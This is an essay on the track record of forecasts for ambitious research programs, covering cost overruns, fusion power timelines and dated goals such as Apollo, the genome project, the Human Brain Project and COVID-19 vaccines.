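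A model by Merrow and colleagues explained 73% of the variation in accuracy using three factors: the share of unproven technology, how much trouble engineers had with impurities during development, and how much site and engineering work was complete. The model would probably do less well on new plants, because the 73% measures its fit to the estimates used to build it. Still, planners can know all three factors fairly early, so they can do better than applying the same correction to every project. Inflation, regulation, strikes and other outside events caused only about a quarter of the total underestimation.

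The plants also did worse on performance than the weapons had. More than half missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up, when they should have been past their initial problems.

### Larger records and later baselines

The largest modern record, in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), compares actual with estimated cost, excluding inflation, for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. Just over half of the projects went over budget, so the median project cost about as much as estimated. But the average ratio of actual to estimated cost, calculated from the figures for each type, is about 1.5, and about 18% of projects cost more than one and a half times their estimates.

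| Type of project | Number | Average overrun factor | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Defense | 115 | 1.52 | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |

A median near 1.0 and an average near 1.5 can both be right because a minority of projects overrun enormously. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) cites an extreme case, a company whose 867 computing projects went 286% over budget on average even though the median project came in 38% under. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found that overruns in 5,392 such projects followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common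 than on a bell curve. As a possible explanation, they suggest that a fault in one component can set off faults in the components that depend on it. Because a single extreme overrun can change the average a great deal, the average is an unreliable correction factor.

These figures only partly support a link with ambition. Aerospace and nuclear projects run far over their estimates, but so do dams and the Olympics, which need little new technology. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou attribute the differences between project types to modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, while most dams and nuclear plants are one-off designs for a particular site. Ambitious research programs are usually one-offs too, so some of their overrun may come from that rather than from their technical novelty.

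NASA's projects are closer to research. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviews every NASA project expected to cost more than $250 million. Its latest review, *NASA* (2026), gives cost and schedule figures for 18 projects in development. The median cost growth was zero, but the costs of four projects had grown by 43% to 64%, and the longest delay was 4.1 years. The Orion crew capsule accounted for 73% of the $4.7 billion total overrun. Orion has now flown and will leave the list, so the total will fall sharply next year even if no other project improves.

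The median of zero is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because most of these projects are unfinished. Two had only just set their budgets, and NASA had cancelled one and stopped or paused work on three more. Of the four that completed development during the review, one was 4% under budget and the others were 47%, 51% and 64% over. The record since 2009 gives a fairer picture. According to GAO's *NASA* (2025), 30 of the 53 major projects that had finished development since then, or were in its last phase, kept their cost growth below 15%, so the median was below 15% too. Three projects connected with Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, accounted for almost half of the total cost overruns.

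NASA's median overruns are also low because the agency sets its official budgets and dates only after the preliminary design review, by which time the team should have finished developing the technology. Overruns look much larger when measured from a project's first estimates. The James Webb Space Telescope originally had a launch date of 2007 and cost estimates as low as $1 billion, Fox News reported in 2019, when the expected cost had reached $9.6 billion. It launched in 2021. Like NASA, Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from a late point, the final decision to build. A promise made before anyone has developed the technology is therefore more like the early estimates in the two RAND studies, which were typically much further off.

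### Late projects and impossible ones

Engineers had good reason to think nearly all of these projects were possible. Marshall and Meckling excluded basic research and inventions such as the first jet engine or the transistor. They studied the next step, in which engineers turn tested ideas into usable equipment, and said that the earlier work was no less uncertain. Merrow and colleagues studied plants that companies had built.

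The overrun factors therefore come mostly from projects that found a solution, and measure how late or expensive it was. They don't measure how often programs fail to find one, because programs that never finish have no overrun factor. Of the 52 major NASA projects that GAO lists as having ended since its reviews began in 2009, NASA cancelled three and two more failed to reach orbit, a failure rate of about 10%. That rate is low, but NASA mostly builds spacecraft of kinds it has built before. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) points out that fusion power, by contrast, has no historical fleet of plants to serve as a reference class.

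Meadows and Marquis did include failures. In the three laboratories where they could make the comparison, unsuccessful projects overran their estimates by more than successful ones, so studies limited to finished projects probably understate overruns as well as failure. They also found companies typically spent more than half of their development budgets on projects that failed technically or commercially. Many of those projects failed because the product didn't sell or the company ran short of staff. A technical failure meant only that one laboratory had given up on one product.

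## How have forecasts of fusion turned out?

Fusion researchers have predicted their own success for more than half a century, and nobody yet knows whether they will build a practical power plant. They want to generate electricity from the reaction that powers the sun, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, but it must be heated to roughly 100 million degrees Celsius. No solid container could hold anything that hot, so some researchers hold the fuel in place with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

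Forecasts of fusion can refer to different milestones. One is a Q of at least 1, where Q is the ratio of the energy the fuel releases to the energy the lasers or heaters put into it. Laser researchers call this ignition. First electricity, when a plant sends power to the grid, takes a much higher Q because lasers and magnets consume far more electricity than reaches the fuel as heat. Commercial power also has to be cheap enough to sell.

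### Forty years of "years away"

Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reports that in 1968 David J. Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, so by about 2003. Stephen Dean, president of the nonprofit Fusion Power Associates, says in Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) that in 1980 the US magnetic fusion program had a deadline of 2000 for building a working power plant. No fusion power plant had been built by either date.

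People may remember such forecasts because they failed. Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University made a broader collection, which he describes in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* He and two colleagues found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated when fusion would arrive. They recorded how many years away each estimate put fusion, using the midpoint if an author gave a range. Adding this number to the year of the forecast gives a calendar date. They counted estimates that an author repeated from someone else as the author's own view. They sorted the estimates into first electricity and commercial power, using their own judgement where the wording was unclear, and fitted curves to the results.

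| Year of forecast | Years remaining | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

The 1993 forecast of fusion failed. The implied date became 19 years later between 1993 and 2003, and almost ten years later again by 2013. It did not change between 2013 and 2023, which is consistent with a correct forecast but doesn't show that the forecast is correct, since a wrong one can be just as stable.

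Takeda argues that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away is therefore wrong. This is true, but a falling number of years remaining is a weak test of progress. If the date holds still, the number should fall by ten every decade. When Takeda and his colleagues fitted straight lines to the whole period, it fell by only 4.3 years per decade for one milestone and 2.5 for the other, so the expected dates were still receding by about six to seven years per decade. (Their text and their regression slopes disagree about which milestone moved faster.)

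The agreement between 2013 and 2023 is also less reliable than it looks. The search was not systematic, and 45 publications over 38 years average little more than one a year. The figures appear to come from a fitted curve, whose values near the end of the period depend heavily on the last few publications. The mix of forecasters also changed during those years, as private companies with ambitious schedules entered the field. Takeda co-founded a fusion engineering company, Kyoto Fusioneering, and is its chief strategist.

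### The National Ignition Campaign

A single program with a budget and a deadline is easier to judge. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a $3.5 billion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, exists mainly to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a gold cylinder smaller than a dime, making it give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized fuel capsule, which makes the rest of the capsule implode. If the implosion is too slow or too lopsided, the fuel doesn't ignite.

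GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) reports that officials set up the National Ignition Campaign in June 2005, with a budget of $1.6 billion and the goal of ignition by the end of September 2011. Congress had asked JASON, a group of independent scientists, to review the laboratory's prospects. JASON reported in 2005 that ignition by 2010 was possible but unlikely, and said much the same in 2009. By 2010 the campaign's cost had passed $2 billion and its deadline had moved to September 2012. Its goals had also grown from igniting the fuel once to doing so repeatedly and reliably.

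The campaign's scientists were more confident than JASON. They planned to make their first attempt with only about 70% of the laser's design energy, because they predicted that enough would reach the capsule despite losses. Early experiments encouraged them because only 6% of the energy escaped, rather than the 15% they had allowed for. But they had so far used plastic substitutes for the real fuel capsules and had not tested at NIF how badly the capsule's surface would deform under near-ignition conditions. GAO noted in 2010 that computer simulations alone could not settle such questions.

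NIF's laser eventually exceeded its design energy, but the capsules didn't behave as predicted. They either imploded too slowly or mixed with the fuel, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012). Edward Moses, who ran NIF, said that the team had improved the quality of its experiments about a hundredfold and needed only to double the pressure to reach the point where the fuel should begin to heat itself. The deadline passed on 30 September 2012 without ignition.

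*So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress* (Broad, 2012) quotes Moses as saying that "science on schedule is a hard thing to do". The laboratory's director compared the deadline to promising a cure for cancer by a certain date. Their caution was reasonable, but in 2009 NIF's proponents had given what Physics Today later called "virtual assurances" of ignition. A warning about the uncertainty would have been more useful to Congress before the deadline.

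By 2016 the government agency in charge was questioning whether NIF could achieve ignition in its existing form, and it set a 2020 deadline for finding out. Its review concluded that the computer codes behind the original predictions lacked necessary physics. Stephen Bodner, a former head of a rival laser program, said the review confirmed his 1995 prediction that instabilities would prevent the symmetrical implosions needed for ignition. But NIF ignited its fuel in December 2022. Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion technology institute, told Gizmodo that it had done so at least ten times by May 2026.

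NIF achieved ignition, as its scientists said it could, but much later than they forecast. Measured from June 2005, they promised ignition in a little over six years and took seventeen and a half, or 2.8 times as long. Measured from October 2010, when the formal two-year campaign of ignition experiments began, they took about 6 times as long as planned. A list of research programs compiled in 2016 would probably have counted NIF as a failure, so some of the programs that such lists count as failures may only be late.

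Bodner foresaw the obstacles better than the laboratory did but was wrong that they would prevent ignition. JASON's forecast has proved the most accurate, but it was also the least specific, since JASON said only that success by 2010 was unlikely. How much the delay mattered depends on what people needed ignition for. Officials told GAO that missing the 2012 date would not immediately harm the weapons program, though the consequences would grow over time. A plan that needed ignition by 2015 would have failed, because ignition did not come until 2022.

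### ITER and the private companies in 2026

The largest magnetic fusion project is ITER, a tokamak that 33 countries are building in southern France. Its main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, a tenfold gain (Q = 10). ITER won't generate electricity. Private companies have promised to supply power to the grid much sooner with smaller machines.

| Project | Milestone | Earlier date | Latest date, as of 2026 |
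|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | First operation | 2025, as a brief test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| ITER | Full plasma current | 2033 | 2036 |
| ITER | Operation with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | SPARC test machine starts | 2025 | "In coming months", as of August 2026 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | First power plant | By about 2033 | Early 2030s |
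| Helion | Polaris prototype makes net electricity | As soon as 2024 | Goal changed |
| Helion | Orion plant supplies electricity | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

ITER's first operation has slipped by nine years, but the test planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value, according to ITER (2024). The four-year delay to operation with deuterium and tritium is a fairer measure of the latest slip. However, the earlier dates in the table come from a 2016 schedule that was itself a revision. In 2018 European auditors found the project 15 years late and 82% over the original 2010 construction cost estimates (Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors’ concerns*, 2018). Their figures imply that ITER was originally due for completion in about 2020. If completion meant the stage now planned for 2039, a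 ten-year plan will have taken 29 years, an overrun factor of 2.9.

ITER was about six months ahead of its newest schedule in November 2026, when workers installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). This is encouraging, but managers set that schedule only in 2024, after many of the difficulties had become clear. The remaining work also includes the experiments, which could still produce unexpected physics.

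Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a better record so far. In 2018 its founders expected to develop a powerful new type of magnet within three years (MIT News, *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*). They considered the magnet the most uncertain part of the plan, and a large prototype worked in 2021. The next step, a tokamak called SPARC that is designed to pass a Q of 1, is late. The goal in 2018 was to have it running by 2025 (American Physical Society, *A Faster Cheaper Path to Fusion Energy*, 2018). It had not started by August 2026, when *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) said it would start in the coming months.

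The date for the company's first power plant has barely moved. MIT researchers said in 2018 that such plants could be demonstrated within 15 years, and the company still promises power in the early 2030s. It therefore has less time than it planned between starting SPARC and running a power plant, and so less time to redesign the plant if SPARC produces unwelcome results.

Helion, another American company, has changed its milestones as well as its dates. It originally said that its Polaris prototype would produce net electricity, meaning more than it consumes, as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the goal is now only to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which a machine could do while consuming far more than it makes. Helion explained that "net electricity" had no clear definition in the industry, although the term is in common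 use. The company has also stopped promising on its website that its first plant will produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year but doesn't define them, so it could meet the target without supplying any power.

Official dates can also sound more ambitious than they are. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) explains that the European Commission wants rules, industry and finance in place by 2034 so that companies can build plants. The Commission set no date for generating electricity. Yet in December 2026 The Brussels Times published *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) under a headline about the EU pledging power plants by 2034.

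### Was money the problem?

Many fusion researchers reply that the old forecasts assumed funding that never came. Carlos Romero Talamás, founder of the startup Terra Fusion, says in Gizmodo that governments never provided enough money and that budgets rose and fell with politics. When funding fell, researchers moved to other fields, and many didn't return when it recovered, so the field lost practical experience as well as time. Ma also expects progress to depend on funding.

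This is a serious defence of forecasts like the one from 1980, because nobody can build a power plant without a construction budget. If the forecasters meant "by 2000, with enough money", and the money didn't come, their forecast was never tested. But this defence works only if they said how much money would be enough. Kennedy gave a figure for the Moon landing, while the World Health Assembly gave none for eradicating polio.

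Projects that did get their money are a partial test of whether a lack of funds explains the missed forecasts. The National Ignition Campaign received about a quarter more than its original budget, and its laser exceeded its design energy, but it still missed its deadline by ten years because the implosions went wrong. ITER's costs have risen repeatedly, and Europe's share alone is now an estimated €25.8 billion, according to Feore. ITER attributed its latest delay to the pandemic, unexpectedly difficult components, quality problems and planning that was "too optimistic", and did not mention a lack of funds. Helion has raised $1.5 billion and still missed its 2024 date.

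So full funding would probably not have been enough to meet the original dates, though it could have brought fusion closer. Governments could have started large machines earlier and tried more designs at once, but we can't tell from the late projects above how much time that would have saved. Private investment may provide better evidence of how much funding matters. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion, about 30% of the fusion industry's total capital raised (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). If the best-funded companies also run many years late, it will be harder to blame the earlier delays mainly on a lack of money.

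Whether the funding defence matters also depends on who is using the forecast. A government deciding whether to pay for fusion wants to know what will happen if it does. Someone planning an electricity grid also has to consider whether the government will pay. If a plant has a 60% chance of working by 2040 with full funding, no chance without it, and a 30% chance of getting it, the planner should put the chance of a working plant by then at 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. By the 1990s fusion researchers had plenty of experience of budget cuts, so a forecast that ignored the risk of more was overoptimistic even if its physics was right. The computing power that OpenAI promised its alignment team raises a similar question about resources.

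### The sceptics and the optimists today

John Holdren, a physicist who began working on fusion in the 1960s and later became President Obama's science adviser, would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. His *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024; updated January 2026) gives his reasons. The best tokamak result with deuterium and tritium came in 2023, when the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power from 35 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of about 0.33. But the whole machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, and Holdren estimates that the fusion power could have generated only about 7 megawatts, roughly one-seventieth of what JET needed to break even.

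NIF's Q is much higher, but it did no better by the same measure. Holdren calculates that NIF's record shot, which released 8.6 megajoules in April 2025, could have produced about an eightieth of the electricity it used. NIF fires about twice a day at best, while a power plant would need about ten shots per second. Its fuel capsules cost around $10,000 each, and a power plant would need them to cost a few cents.

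These comparisons are somewhat harsh, because neither machine was designed to generate power efficiently. JET used copper magnets, for example, while ITER and SPARC have superconducting ones that waste much less electricity. Holdren's other objections apply to the new designs too. Fusion releases fast neutrons that weaken the reactor's structure and make it radioactive, and a plant must also produce its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature. Even if engineers solve these problems, the plant may cost too much to compete.

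Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told World Nuclear News that his company will put commercial fusion on the grid in the 2030s. Its scientists are confident about SPARC partly because they designed it for a Q above 10, so it could fall well short of that and still pass 1. The National Ignition Campaign's scientists also thought they had energy to spare. But SPARC's designers have better evidence than the campaign had in 2010, because they can draw on decades of experiments with similar machines, and one of these, JET, has reached a third of the Q that SPARC needs to break even.

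Romero Talamás is less specific about the grid. He expects a machine to produce more energy than all its equipment consumes within about ten years, with large-scale deployment to follow. He and Holdren could both be right, since a machine could break even in 2036 and the first profitable plant could take another 14 years. Mumgaard and Holdren disagree more directly. Success at SPARC would support Mumgaard's physics but wouldn't answer most of Holdren's objections, because SPARC will run in short pulses and won't generate electricity.

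## What happened to other programs that set a date?

The argument about commercial fusion won't be settled until at least the 2030s, but many other programs set dates that have already passed. The table below lists cases, both hits and misses, in which a program or its leader publicly named a result and a date that passed before December 2026. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the share that succeeded doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed in general.

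| Promise | Made | Date promised | Outcome | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land a man on the Moon and bring him home | May 1961 | End of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.9 |
| Put an artificial heart into a human | 1964 | End of the decade | Temporary heart in 1969, permanent one in 1982 | 0.9 or about 3 |
| Eradicate smallpox | Program began January 1967 | End of 1976 | Last natural case in October 1977 | 1.1 |
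| Have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing | April 1984 | About April 1986 | First US trial in 1987 | 1.7 |
| Eradicate polio | May 1988 | End of 2000 | Virus still circulating | Over 3 |
| Sequence the human genome | October 1990 | End of 2005 | April 2003, by that year's definition | 0.8 |
| Repeatedly correct errors in an encoded quantum bit | December 2002 | 2007 | 2021 | About 3.7 |
| Eliminate suffering and death from cancer | February 2003 | 2015 | Not achieved | Over 1.8 |
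| Simulate a human brain | July 2009 | July 2019 | Not achieved when the project ended in 2023 | Over 1.4 |
| Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease | May 2012 | 2025 | Two drugs that slow it | Over 1 |
| Deliver a few hundred million COVID-19 vaccine doses | May 2020 | End of 2020 | 300 million by the end of April 2021 | 1.5 |

Apollo and the Human Genome Project finished early, and smallpox eradication was about ten months late. Four of the programs had still not delivered by December 2026. "Over" marks a program that has not yet delivered, so its factor is a minimum.

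Several of these scores depend on how the goal is worded. In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing within two years, though people often remember her as promising the vaccine itself by then. Her hope for testing was about sixteen months too optimistic, and more than forty years later there is still no licensed vaccine. Gelman's *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, a post on a statistician's blog, includes the artificial heart among the misses. But the surgeon Denton Cooley implanted one in April 1969, and it kept the patient alive for about 64 hours until a transplant. If the goal was a permanent artificial heart, the first attempt came in December 1982.

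The cancer goal came from Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute. He said he meant turning cancer into a disease people could live with, not curing every case. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. The quantum goal came from a roadmap that a panel of physicists wrote for a US intelligence research agency. The panel wanted researchers to spread one unit of quantum information over several physical ones, so that they could repeatedly detect and correct errors. A team at Honeywell did this for both main types of error in 2021.

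### The genome and the medicine that was supposed to follow

In 1990 many scientists doubted that the Human Genome Project could meet its date. The existing way of reading DNA was far too slow and expensive for three billion letters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots*, so the project first had to develop a faster one. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the project in 1988, says in NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) that the committee didn't know whether 99.9% accuracy was possible. The finished sequence was 99.99% accurate, or one wrong letter in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000.

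Observers could see how much work the Human Genome Project had left. The project finished a rough draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule, according to *Research Goals*, a history by the US Department of Energy. The draft covered 90% of the regions that contain genes and had about 150,000 gaps. By 2003, fewer than 400 gaps were left.

The medical benefits were much harder to forecast. When President Clinton celebrated the draft at the White House, he said that genome science would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. He gave no date, so this was closer to a slogan than a forecast. Francis Collins, who led NHGRI, did set a date. In 2000 he made six predictions for 2010, and in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) he judged that all six had come true, "with some caveats".

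That score is less impressive than it sounds, because Collins graded his own predictions and some were vague or hard to get wrong. He made one specific and correct prediction, that the United States would ban genetic discrimination, which Congress did in 2008. But he also predicted that "many" primary-care providers would begin to practise genetic medicine, without giving a number, and that access would remain unequal. In the article where he graded the predictions, he called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and said that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. The score and this assessment can both be right because his predictions were mostly about which tests and services would exist, and hardly at all about whether patients would be healthier.

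HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* quotes Collins as saying in 2010 that most of the medical revolution would come over the next 10 to 20 years. He gave good reasons for the delay. The common genetic variants found so far explained only a small part of the inherited risk of common diseases, and new drugs take a long time to develop and usually fail. He was more accurate about sequencing one person's genome, which he expected to cost less than $1,000 within three to five years. By late 2015, NHGRI put the cost at under $1,500. Funders could have relied on the researchers' forecasts about sequencing, but success at sequencing was poor evidence of when the medical benefits would arrive.

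### Ten years to a human brain

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that he would simulate a human brain in a computer. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article published on the tenth anniversary of the talk, reports that he said "We can do it within 10 years" and offered to send a hologram to talk to the audience.

At the time, his team had a model of a small piece of rat brain with about 10,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 8.6 million times as many. To reach that in ten years, the team would have had to double the size of its model 23 times, or about once every five months. The fastest supercomputers were then doubling in speed a little less than once a year. Size was arguably the easier part, because nobody had the data on how all those neurons connect.

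The European Union made Markram's idea one of its two flagship research programs in 2013. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that in 2014 Markram and two colleagues on the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left the project. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the committee with a larger one. The project changed direction several times before it closed in September 2023.

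The Human Brain Project did produce useful science. Researchers built an atlas of about 200 brain regions, and one team began a trial with 356 patients to test whether computer models of their brains could help surgeons treat epilepsy. Researchers also made a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The map has around 5 million neurons, about one seventeen-thousandth of the number in a human brain, and it is not a working simulation. Viktor Jirsa, a member of the project's board, said in 2023 that researchers now had all the tools they needed to build a digital twin of a brain, but he didn't say when they would build one.

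In Markram's defense, he lost control of the project after two years, and it received only €607 million of a promised €1 billion. We can't know what he would have done with the rest, but the missing 39% looks small compared with the gap between 5 million neurons and 86 billion. Many neuroscientists had also called the aim far-fetched before funding fell short.

### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

Lack of money is a much weaker excuse in the case of Alzheimer's disease. When the Obama administration released its draft goals in January 2012, existing drugs only eased some symptoms temporarily. *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025* (Neergaard, 2012) pointed out that the draft set a 2025 deadline for effective treatment and prevention but gave no details of how to fund the research. But *National Alzheimer's Project*, a June 2026 GAO audit, reports that National Institutes of Health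 spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose nearly ninefold, from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the project, concedes in its *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) that the disease is "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". The word "entirely" makes the miss sound smaller than it was. The plan's first goal is to "prevent and effectively treat" the disease by 2025, but a page later the goal is to "prevent or effectively treat" it, which is much easier to achieve.

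There has been real progress on Alzheimer's disease. Regulators have approved two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, that slow it in its early stages, and doctors can now use a blood test to help diagnose it instead of relying on brain scans or spinal taps. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months. Patients still get worse, so it is debatable whether this counts as effective treatment, and nobody claims that the drug prevents the disease.

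GAO mainly criticized HHS for not being able to tell how far along it was. The department had never set measurable near-term goals for the project as a whole. For several years it published an appendix with targets and dates for some activities, but it stopped in 2020 because the work was onerous and few people seemed interested. HHS replied that its agencies already have their own goals. Those may help each agency manage its grants, but nobody could have used them in 2018 to judge whether the 2025 date was still realistic. The Genome Project's managers, by contrast, could track their progress by counting gaps in the sequence.

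Officials and patient groups also told GAO that progress towards a cure is unpredictable. If so, the 2025 date was a way to attract attention and money, and it may have done that very well, but families should not have read it as a forecast.

### COVID-19 vaccines came early, and the doses came late

In late June 2020, researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts, with an average of 25 years' experience, when three milestones would be reached. Each expert gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date, and McGill Newsroom published the averages.

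| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April to May 2021 |

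All three arrived before the experts' earliest dates. Measured from the survey, the overrun factors are between 0.5 and 0.7. The three errors are related, because a quick trial makes every later step quicker too. The public was also too pessimistic. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, put the same questions to about 2,000 Americans and Canadians, whose median guesses for public availability were August and September 2021. US officials' forecast of early 2021 was closer.

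Experienced forecasters were also too pessimistic about COVID-19 vaccines. *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu) combined the forecasts of ten experts and eleven people from the top 1% of Metaculus, a forecasting website. In June 2020 the group's median date for the first approval in the United States or Europe was May 2021. The group gave only a 12% chance that a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December 2020, the day Pfizer and BioNTech reported 95%. That forecast has a Brier penalty of (0.12 − 1)² = 0.77, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. By September the group had improved, and its median date for an emergency authorisation in the United States was January 2021, a month later than the actual date.

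Other forecasts from 2020 moved in the same direction. UnHerd reported on forecasters who in late April gave a 5% chance that the United States would approve a vaccine before April 2021 with enough doses for 25 million people. They later raised this to 49%, and the United States met that deadline. The Center for Global Development, using a model built from expert interviews, estimated a 50% chance of an approvable vaccine by the end of April 2021.

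A forecast based on how long past vaccines took would have been far less accurate than any of these. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* reports that new vaccines had taken between 4 and 28 years, and cites a New York Times estimate that a COVID-19 vaccine might arrive in 2036. The experts had already set aside most of this history when they guessed 15 months, but their guess was still too long.

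There were good reasons to expect COVID-19 vaccines to take less time than earlier ones. Companies normally finish one stage before they pay for the next, but the US government's program, Operation Warp Speed, paid them to prepare for manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* explains that scientists had also studied related coronaviruses for years and that messenger RNA technology was ready to try. Much of the delay with earlier vaccines had come from waiting for money and completing stages one at a time, so a reference class built from them reflected a process that no longer applied.

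Luck also helped. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the groups. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people on placebo and 8 on the vaccine fell ill, an efficacy of about 1 − 8/162, or 95%. A difference that large is clear after relatively few infections. The forecasters had expected a vaccine with emergency authorisation to be about 50% effective, which would have taken many more cases to establish.

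Warp Speed still missed its own target. In May 2020 its scientific leader, Moncef Slaoui, told President Trump he was confident of delivering "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year (WGCU, 2021). The administration promised 300 million doses by January, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021). By 30 December the program had distributed about 12.4 million, or 4% of the promised number, and health workers had given about 2.8 million first doses, according to GAO's *Vaccine distribution, supply chain, testing still present challenges federal pandemic response*. McAndrew and colleagues' forecasters had been too pessimistic. In July they gave a 10% chance that even 100,000 people would get a vaccine by the end of the year.

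I would call this program's result mixed. It solved the scientific problem sooner than nearly everyone expected, but filling and shipping the vials took four months longer than promised, even though people usually expect manufacturing to be more predictable than research.

### Two bets

Programs that miss a date they set rarely lose anything except some credibility. Losing a bet means losing the stake, and a bet also needs an opponent who will insist on a clear result. At even stakes, people should bet only if they believe they have at least a 50% chance of winning.

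In 1981 the physicist Kip Thorne bet the astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker a case of wine that someone would detect gravitational waves before 2000. These are tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts when massive objects such as black holes collide. Both men thought the waves existed, but they disagreed about how strong they would be and how sensitive detectors would become. Thorne lost the bet, because the first detection came in September 2015, at the LIGO observatory he had helped to found. It took 34 years instead of 19, an overrun factor of 1.8.

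In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity that underlies consciousness. Koch conceded in June 2023. By then several theories were competing, and a large experiment designed to test two of them against each other had given mixed results. Koch then offered to bet again for another 25 years.

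Both researchers were too optimistic about their own fields, though they were only betting wine. Two bets can't tell us much about how common this is, but they are useful to compare. Thorne knew what a detection would look like and roughly how much more sensitive the instruments had to become, and his field needed 16 more years. Researchers in Koch's field have no agreed theory of what they are looking for, so nobody can say how far they are from finding it.

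### What separates the hits from the misses?

*The Science of Moonshots* argues that successful programs have a clear goal, a clear way to reach it, and good management. The cases here suggest four more specific features: a known mechanism, a measurable end point, progress that adds up piece by piece, and steady funding. Apollo, the Genome Project and smallpox eradication had all four to a large degree, but each feature has a counterexample.

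Every program in the table that met its date started with a known mechanism for reaching its goal. A Soviet rocket had already carried a man into orbit when Kennedy proposed going to the Moon, and smallpox vaccine was more than 150 years old when the intensified eradication program began in 1967. Nobody knew how to stop Alzheimer's disease, end deaths from cancer or make a computer think like a brain when programs set dates for doing so.

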